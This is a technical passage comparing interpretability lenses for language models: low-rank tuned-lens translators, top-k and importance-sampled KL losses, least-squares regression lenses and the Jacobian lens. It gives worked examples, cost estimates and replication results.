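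Truncation works poorly here because it ranks directions by the size of the weights, whether or not the activations vary along them. Real activations vary at least slightly in every direction, but a large weight on a nearly constant coordinate still has little effect. The readout also removes some differences between translators. For example, the final normalisation removes the length of the vector, so doubling the translator's output does not change the predictions. Many different matrices can therefore give nearly the same predictions. Some have low rank, but nothing in ordinary training favours those.

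The optimizer may affect which translator training finds. AdamW rescales each weight's gradient, so weights that hardly affect the loss can still grow, whereas plain gradient descent would leave them closer to zero. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* trained its tuned lenses with Muon, an optimizer designed to maximize the effective rank of each update. The rank of a full translator therefore depends partly on how it was trained, and it would be risky to treat it as a property of the language model.

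A fairer truncation would multiply the correction by the square root of the activations' covariance matrix before the decomposition, so that each direction is weighted by how much the activations vary along it. If only a few directions remained important after this weighting, the part of the map that matters would be low-rank after all.

### Scoring only the likeliest tokens

The translator's size does not change the number of vocabulary scores. To reduce the memory these scores take, Pettyjohn and colleagues tested two losses that compare the lens and the model on selected tokens.

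Top-k truncation, the simpler loss, keeps only the model's k most probable tokens. It rescales the model's and the lens's distributions to add up to 1 over these tokens and takes the KL divergence between them. The lens computes scores only for these tokens, so this loss needs the least memory. Unlike the full KL, it does not depend on how much probability the lens gives to the tokens left out.

Take a vocabulary of five words that might follow "She opened the":

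| Word | Model P | Lens Q | P · ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.277 |
| box | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.208 |
| book | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.104 |
| window | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| letter | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.080 |

The full KL divergence is the sum of the last column, 0.301 nats. With k = 2, the loss compares only "door" and "box". After rescaling, both the model and the lens give them probabilities of 0.571 and 0.429, so the loss is zero and training stops. But the lens still gives these two words a total probability of 35%, while the model gives them 70%.

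A related loss has a different bias. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) studied how to train a small language model on a larger one's stored predictions. In the version of top-k they analyse, the small model's probabilities still cover the whole vocabulary, but the target is zero outside the top k. This pushes the small model towards probabilities of 0.571 for "door", 0.429 for "box" and zero for the other three words, which makes it overconfident.

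### An exact head and a sampled tail

The second loss calculates the terms for the k likeliest tokens (the head) exactly and estimates the sum over all other tokens (the tail) from a random sample. With m tokens t₁ to t_m drawn independently from a distribution R over the tail, the estimate is

Σ P(v) log( P(v)/Q(v) ) over the head + (1/m) Σ ( P(tᵢ)/R(tᵢ) ) log( P(tᵢ)/Q(tᵢ) ) over the draws

The factor P/R corrects for how often each token comes up. This technique is called importance sampling. The expected value of a single draw's term is a sum over the tail, in which R cancels:

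Σ R(v) · ( P(v)/R(v) ) · log( P(v)/Q(v) ) = Σ P(v) log( P(v)/Q(v) )

That is exactly the tail's share of the KL divergence. Averaging m draws doesn't change the expectation, and adding the head's share gives the full KL. R only has to be positive wherever P is. The gradient is also correct on average, because neither the draws nor their weights depend on the translator.

Pettyjohn and colleagues draw tail tokens in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Every weight P/R is then equal to the tail's total probability. In the example, the head contributes 0.277 + 0.208 = 0.485, the tail's probability is 0.3, and a single draw gives one of three estimates:

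| Word drawn | Chance | 0.3 · ln(P/Q) | Estimate of the KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | 1/2 | −0.208 | 0.277 |
| window | 1/3 | 0 | 0.485 |
| letter | 1/6 | −0.483 | 0.002 |

The average, weighted by the chances, is 0.301, as it should be. The estimates have a standard deviation of 0.16.

Anshumann and colleagues instead skip the head and draw every token from the model's distribution. This method is also unbiased, but much noisier. With three draws, so that both methods score three words, its standard deviation in the example is 0.39.

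This loss requires Q(v) to be the lens's true probability, so the program must still compute the softmax denominator over the whole vocabulary. It computes the scores in chunks, adds the exponentials of each chunk's scores to a running total, and then discards the chunk. The sampled loss therefore saves memory but requires most of the arithmetic of the full KL.

Pettyjohn and colleagues averaged the gradient over 4,000 samples on an artificial problem with 200 tokens. The average matched the exact gradient to within 0.2%, while the gradient of top-k truncation was off by 63%. The guarantee covers only the raw gradient. Clipping and AdamW both transform it nonlinearly, so training can still produce a different result than it would with the full KL.

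### Memory, speed and accuracy on GPT-2

The table compares the losses for rank-64 translators trained on GPT-2 Small for 1,000 steps. Memory is the peak per GPU, and speed is in thousands of tokens per second on four A100s.

| Loss | Memory (GB) | Speed | KL, first four layers | KL, mean of 12 layers | KL, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full KL | 16.3 | 61 | 1.019 | 0.600 | 0.043 |
| Top 256 | 4.7 | 96 | 1.893 | 1.053 | 0.054 |
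| Top 512 | 4.8 | 55 | 1.631 | 0.903 | 0.050 |
| Top 1,024 | 5.0 | 29 | 1.413 | 0.780 | 0.046 |
| Head 256, tail 256 | 8.2 | 51 | 1.062 | 0.637 | 0.067 |
| Sampling only, 512 | 8.2 | 50 | 1.334 | 0.879 | 0.194 |
| Sampling only, 1,536 | 8.7 | 46 | 1.944 | 1.618 | 1.073 |

Top-k truncation works well at the last layer and badly at the first few. A likely reason is that an early lens starts with much of its probability on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and the truncated loss doesn't correct this. Near the output, the logit lens already assigns those tokens roughly the right probability.

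The sampled tail almost matches the full KL at the early layers. Its last-layer result is worse than top-k's in the table, but it varied a lot, from 0.045 to 0.067 across three seeds with 512 tokens in the head and 512 in the tail. Someone who only needs late layers can save the most memory with top-k. Comparing all layers requires the sampled tail or the full KL, because top-k would exaggerate the difference between early and late layers.

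Top-k is faster than the full KL only for small k. At k = 1,024 it runs at less than half the speed, although it computes only about 2% of the scores. GPUs multiply by the whole unembedding very efficiently, but they are slow at collecting a different set of rows for each position. Storing a copy of these rows for each position can also use more memory than top-k saves. For 8,192 positions, with 512 tokens each and a width of 4,096, the copies would fill 68.7 GB. The team wrote a GPU routine that computes each score without storing the copies and needs 0.15 GB.

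With pure sampling, the lens got worse as the number of draws rose from 512 to 1,536, although more draws should make an unbiased estimate less noisy. With 1,536 draws, the training loss also rose, from 3.58 at step 500 to 4.09 at step 1,000. Seed variation can't explain this, because repeating the runs at 512 and 1,024 draws gave nearly the same values. The cause may be an interaction with the optimizer or a fault in the code. Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude only that this training recipe is unstable.

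Pure sampling worked well when Anshumann and colleagues used it to train whole language models. With about 12 distinct tokens per position, the gradient was 4° away from the exact one, compared with 30° for the top 300 tokens, and the small model reached the same loss as with full distributions. This result doesn't carry over directly to affine maps, but it suggests that the instability is not inherent in sampling.

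The savings also depend on how much of the memory the vocabulary scores take up. They take up most of it on GPT-2, where a small model processes many tokens at once. For Llama 3 8B with 194 lenses and sequences of 1,024 tokens, the sampled tail lowered peak memory only from 24.4 GB to 21.1 GB, and top-k lowered it to 22.3 GB. At 4,096 tokens, the full KL ran out of memory on the 40 GB card, but both partial-vocabulary losses still fitted.

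### The 70B and 405B runs

Pettyjohn and colleagues trained the largest set of lenses so far, 482 on Llama 3.3 70B, using the same kinds of hookpoint as on the 8B model. At rank 64, the lenses together have 509 million parameters, less than a tenth of the 5.4 billion that one full translator per layer would have in total. Full translators at all 482 hookpoints would need 388 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer state, and the team's software keeps a complete copy of these on every GPU.

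Low-rank translators made this run possible. The sampled-tail loss wasn't necessary, since memory peaked at 34.7 GB per GPU with it and 35.5 GB with the full KL, and both fit on a 40 GB card.

Without a full-rank lens for the 70B model, it is unknown how much rank 64 reduces accuracy there. The near-perfect detection of prompt injections mentioned earlier is weak evidence, because the untrained logit lens did slightly better on the same five tasks (0.999). A more informative experiment tried to improve answers to two-step questions by adding information about the missing step to the residual stream, using lenses to choose the layer. On 100 questions, at a deliberately excessive strength, the layer chosen with the trained lens gave 82% of the best possible gain, while the layer chosen with the logit lens, the last one, gave 66%.

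The lenses differ on a finer measure, the layer after which a lens's top answer no longer changes. On the 8B model, where a full-rank reference exists, this layer came four to five layers earlier, on average, for the full-rank lens than for low-rank lenses trained with partial-vocabulary losses. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of rank from that of the loss, but claims about when a model "decides" on an answer could depend on either.

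The eight-step test on Llama 3.1 405B used one rank-64 translator per layer and top-k truncation with k = 256. The 126 translators have 266 million parameters, compared with 33.8 billion at full rank. Memory peaked at 37.1 GB on each of 96 GPUs, and the loss fell from 57.6 to 40.2. The run tested only whether the code can load the model, divide it among the GPUs and update the translators. Trimigno and colleagues also calculated memory use for a 70B and a 405B model, but trained no lenses on either.

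## Lenses fitted by least squares or averaged Jacobians

Two other methods map layer l to the output without gradient descent on a KL loss. One uses linear regression to predict the model's final-layer vector from the intermediate vector. The other, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, averages the derivatives of the final-layer vector with respect to the intermediate vector. Both produce one d × d matrix per layer, which replaces the translator in front of the frozen normalisation and unembedding.

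### Regression onto the final layer

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, developed the regression method. Let hᵢ be the vector at layer l for token i, and zᵢ the last layer's output for the same token. They choose the matrix A that minimises

Σ ‖Ahᵢ − zᵢ‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to A to zero gives the normal equations:

AG = C, with G = Σ hᵢhᵢᵀ and C = Σ zᵢhᵢᵀ

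If G has an inverse, A = CG⁻¹. A program can add each token's contribution to the sums G and C and then discard the token's vectors, so memory use doesn't grow with the amount of text. For Llama 3 8B, G and C together take 134 MB per layer in 32-bit precision, or 4.3 GB for all 32 layers. Appending a 1 to every hᵢ would add a bias, but Yom Din and colleagues didn't fit one.

The fit needs no learning rate or schedule, and it never computes vocabulary scores, which take most of the compute in lens training. By the same operation count as before, fitting lenses for all layers of Llama 3 8B on 1 million tokens would take two to three minutes on an A100 at 40% of its peak speed. Solving the equations adds about as much arithmetic as running the model on a few hundred tokens.

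Yom Din and colleagues used 9,000 Wikipedia sentences for fitting and 3,000 for validation, taking one random position from each. This avoids correlation between neighbouring tokens, but the sample is small. Their largest GPT-2 has a width of 1,600, so the fit for each output coordinate has 5.6 equations per unknown. If the data were Gaussian, estimation noise would raise the held-out squared error about 22% above that of the best linear map, so more sentences would probably have improved the results.

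In the early layers of this model, the map's top token matched the model's at 28% to 45% of positions and was among the model's top ten at 62% to 82%. Up to layer 44 of 48, the map's rate of exact matches was more than 20 percentage points higher than the logit lens's. On BERT, which fills in missing words, the researchers also judged by hand whether the top five words fitted the sentence. With the regression map, 85.4% of them did, compared with 52.8% without it.

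They also swapped corpora on a 24-layer GPT-2. Maps fitted on news matched 5.5% less often on Wikipedia than maps fitted on Wikipedia, and the reverse swap reduced matches by 8%. They conclude that the maps capture general features of the model. But both corpora are edited English prose, so the drop could be larger on code or other languages.

A later variant in *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) restricts the map's rank to 1% of the model's width and fits it by gradient descent on the squared error. Unlike the low-rank translators described earlier, which add a correction to the identity, this map has no identity term, so at a width of 1,600 it computes the whole final vector from 16 numbers.

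### How squared error differs from KL

A full regression fits each coordinate of the final vector with its own row of A, so squared error does not favour the largest coordinates at the expense of the others. Weighting the errors by any fixed, invertible matrix W changes the condition to W(AG − C) = 0, which has the same solution as before. Fixed weights matter only when the rows of A cannot be fitted independently, as under a rank limit.

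The KL divergence gives different results because the weight it gives an error changes from token to token. Suppose an error in the final vector changes the difference between two tokens' scores by 1. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, the divergence is 0.12 nats. If it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 0.004 or 0.007 nats, depending on the direction of the error. Squared error is the same in both cases. It also penalises errors in the final vector's length, which the normalisation removes before decoding.

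The two losses also handle uncertainty differently. Suppose a layer-10 vector leaves two equally likely outcomes at the last layer, where the scores for "Paris", "London" and "the" are either 5, −5 and 3 or −5, 5 and 3. Regression predicts the average final vector, which (ignoring the normalisation) gives scores of 0, 0 and 3 and a 91% probability for "the", although the model would not rank "the" first in either case. The best lens under KL instead averages the probabilities, giving "Paris" and "London" 44% each and "the" 12%.

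Regression therefore takes much less compute, but it can produce tokens that are a compromise between possible outcomes, especially at early layers, where more of the outcome is undecided. It is unclear how much accuracy regression loses in practice, because Yom Din and colleagues did not compare the two methods either.

### Averaging derivatives

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, the entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final vector per unit of a very small change in coordinate j of the intermediate vector. Because of attention, a change at position t can affect the final vector at t and at every later position t′. The lens matrix is the average

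Jₗ = E[ ∂z(t′) / ∂hₗ(t) ]

over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t in the same prompt. The readout is

softmax(U · norm(Jₗhₗ))

Setting Jₗ to the identity gives the logit lens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues took z from the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.

Regression includes information that later layers will add from other positions, while the averaged Jacobian measures only the effect of the current layer's hidden state, h. For example, let the final state be a single number, z = h + g, where attention brings in g from an earlier word. Suppose g averages 0.8h in ordinary text because nearby words share a topic. Regressing z on h gives a slope of 1.8, since a high h predicts a high g. The derivative of z with respect to h is 1, since changing h at this position doesn't change g.

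By Stein's lemma, the least-squares fit and the averaged Jacobian would agree if activations were Gaussian and the final state depended on h alone. For z = h³ and a standard normal h, both the average derivative and the regression slope are 3. If h is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3 but the slope is 1. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object on these grounds to an analysis by Yan and colleagues that treats the J-lens as approximate least squares. Real activations are heavy-tailed rather than Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

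Ostrow and colleagues also point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble the Jacobian of any actual prompt. If a direction makes "yes" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half, its average effect is zero, and the lens misses it. In their analysis, the lens favours directions whose effect is large, steady over later positions and consistent between contexts. It is therefore more likely to capture the topic of a document than information that the model uses differently in each context.

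### One backward pass per coordinate

A backward pass computes the gradient of a weighted sum of the final coordinates with respect to every earlier activation. To get row i of the matrix, the program gives coordinate i a weight of 1 at every position and all other coordinates a weight of 0, then averages the gradient over the positions t. A full Jacobian takes d backward passes per prompt, and the same passes produce the matrices for all layers.

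The published pseudocode sums over t′, but the formula averages over it. If all prompts have 128 tokens and every pair of positions counts equally, summing multiplies the matrix by 64.5. The final normalisation removes that factor, so the readout is the same.

The method uses little text but a lot of computation. The usual recipe uses 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 128,000 tokens, about 1/500 of the number used to train the original tuned lens. But Llama 3 8B needs 4,096 backward passes per prompt, or about 7 × 10¹⁵ operations. At 40% of an A100's peak speed, this takes about one minute per prompt and 16 hours for the full recipe, compared with an estimated 12.5 hours for a tuned lens.

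Random projections reduce the number of backward passes. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) starts each pass from a random vector c instead of a single coordinate. The pass returns g = Jᵀc at every layer, and the average of gcᵀ over many random vectors approximates Jᵀ. *jspace-lenses*, a repository of fitted lenses, lists 1,000 prompts and 32 projections for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the fit used 32 projections per prompt, it took 1/128 as many backward passes as the exact method.

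The saving from random projections adds noise to the matrix. With m random vectors in total and a model of width d, the projections alone cause a relative error of at least about √(d/m), which is 36% for 32,000 vectors and a width of 4,096. This error is spread over thousands of directions, so tokens with a clear lead should stay on top, but the order of tokens with close scores could change.

Errors in the code can be hard to notice. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four wrong attempts that all returned plausible numbers. For example, using a layer's input instead of its output produced a matrix with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the published one. One useful test is to check that the matrix at the target layer is exactly the identity.

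### The current prediction or an intermediate concept

A tuned lens estimates what the model will predict at the current position. A J-lens estimates which words the current vector makes the model more likely, on average, to produce now or later. The difference matters when the model works out an answer in steps.

In one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before answering "red". Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens's top word changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" from earlier to later layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward. They conclude that it skips ahead to the answer because it can infer the type of answer early and then give the most likely word of that type. "Mars" appeared in its readout at some layers, but at a lower rank.

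They also assembled six sets of prompts with a known intermediate word that was neither in the text nor the next token. The J-lens recovered these words best on all six, and the tuned lens did worse than the logit lens overall. The tuned lens recovered almost none of the words on two sets, but the next token there was a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict it had little chance of recovering the intermediate word. However, the tuned lens matched the model's next-token distribution best at every depth, and the J-lens matched it less well than the logit lens through most of the network.

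The intervention results are stronger evidence for the J-lens, because they don't depend on which words a reader hopes to find. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. The older lenses still had about half the J-lens's effect in this test, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far when it calls their usefulness for interventions "largely absent".

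Gurnee and colleagues report another weakness of their tuned lens. In the first third of the model, its matrix was almost the identity, and without the bias, its readout was almost the same as the logit lens's. They infer that the lens's output at those layers did not depend on its input. This may not be true of other models. A lens like that would predict the same token at every position, so it could match the early-layer agreement that Lombardo and colleagues measured only if that token were the model's first choice at a fifth or more of all positions.

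The J-lens's readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It also has directions only for single tokens, so in a transcript about blackmail it showed "black". To cover longer words, the team had Claude write short passages leading up to each of about 12,700 words, then averaged the activations at the end of each word's passages. They used these averages in the regularised discriminant described earlier for concept probes, with "the model is about to say this word" as the concept. This method recovered "blackmail", but it sometimes skipped ahead, as a tuned lens does, and it needed a few hundred passages per word.

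### How many prompts the average needs

Gurnee and colleagues fitted lenses on 1 to 1,000 prompts. With ten prompts, the J-lens already recovered intermediate words better than the other two lenses, and more prompts brought modest gains. The notes to Anthropic's reference code describe about 100 prompts as usable.

Ten prompts contain 1,280 tokens, fewer than the width of most large models, so a regression on them would not have enough data to determine its coefficients. Ten prompts can be enough for the J-lens because each one provides complete matrices of derivatives, and averaging only has to smooth out the differences between contexts.

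An outside engineer measured how the error of the lens matrix changes with the number of prompts on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. He used 128-token passages from Wikipedia and an NVIDIA L4, a small data-centre GPU. The error fell as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. Layer 4 had about four times the error of layer 20, so it would need about 16 times as many prompts to reach the same precision.

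An error that falls as 1/√n has no saturation point, and going from 100 to 1,000 prompts still reduces it by a factor of 3.2. He treats this as agreement with Anthropic that quality saturates at 100 prompts. The two can both be true if the top words stop changing long before the matrix does.

His cost figures mostly agree with one another:

| Reported figure | Check |
|---|---|
| 22.4 seconds per prompt | 6.2 hours for 1,000 prompts, against his 6.7 |
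| 40 minutes for 100 prompts | 24 seconds each, which gives 6.7 hours |
| 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations for 1,000 prompts | matches two operations per token for each of the 302 million weights in the layers, within 4% |
| 12% of the GPU's peak | implies a peak of 30 trillion operations per second, the L4's 32-bit speed |
| 5 ms per pass plus 9 ms per layer | 23.7 seconds per prompt back to layer 4, or about 28 through all 24 layers |

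The exception is his cost formula, 2 · N · T · d · n, where T is the number of tokens per prompt. He defines N as an overhead constant of about 0.95, which would give only 2.5 × 10⁸ operations. The formula works if N is roughly the number of weights, so he probably left the parameter count out of the definition.

The L4 is about four times as fast in 16-bit precision, so a better-optimised program could cut these times considerably. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial chapter, reports a fitting time of about 11 hours on a laptop for a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters and 100 prompts.

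### The failed replication on GPT-2

Another independent researcher compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 by measuring how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 held-out prompts. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium. Fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 changed the results little.

The result depended heavily on how many initial positions the fit skipped. At the early layers of GPT-2 Small, the average rank of the correct token was 8,320 with none skipped, 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32 skipped. The logit lens was still better every time, with ranks between 1 and 43.

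The first tokens of a text often have extreme activations and attract attention from many later positions. If one position in 128 has derivatives 100 times as large as the others, it contributes 44% of the average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that much of the Jacobian's magnitude comes from each position's effect on itself and from a few specific positions, which is consistent with a few positions dominating the average. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from skipping early tokens on Sonnet 4.5, so the benefit of skipping them varies between models. Among published fits, the OLMo lenses skip four positions, while *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* skips 16.

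The J-lens's loss on next-token rank is consistent with the original paper, which reports the same weakness. The J-lens also did worse on a second test, which counts more heavily against it. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, it gave the next five tokens 8 to 9 nats less log-probability than the logit lens did, even though its average includes effects on later positions. But neither test measured how well the lenses find unspoken intermediate words, the task on which the J-lens did best. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which makes it hard to beat there.

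Rank can also be a misleading score. When the researcher kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries, the J-lens appeared to win at seven of 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

The engineer who timed the fits also found that the raw J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 Medium. Adding a multiple of the identity to the matrix fixed this, and at layer 12 the corrected lens scored 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens. Most of the recovery is to be expected, because a large enough multiple turns any such lens into the logit lens. Only the small lead at layer 12 suggests that the Jacobian helped, and some of his samples had only 32 items.

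The best available evidence that the method can work, despite the failure on GPT-2, comes from newer models. *JLence* reports reproducing the method and its experiments on Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. An outside team with early access to the paper reproduced several findings on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 25 prompts and skipping the first four tokens. The method may therefore need a larger or more recent model than GPT-2, though these attempts also tested different things from the failed one.

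### Comparing the three methods

The costs below are estimates for all layers of Llama 3 8B on one A100 at 40% of its peak speed.

| | Tuned lens | Least squares | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | the model's output distribution | the final-layer vector | average effect on present and later final vectors |
| Data | 65.5 million tokens in the original recipe | 9,000 sentences, one position each, for GPT-2 | 100 to 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens |
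| Cost | 12.5 hours | two to three minutes per million tokens | 1.6 to 16 hours |
| Known failure | skips ahead to the final prediction | can favour a compromise token | poor next-token agreement, noisy early layers |
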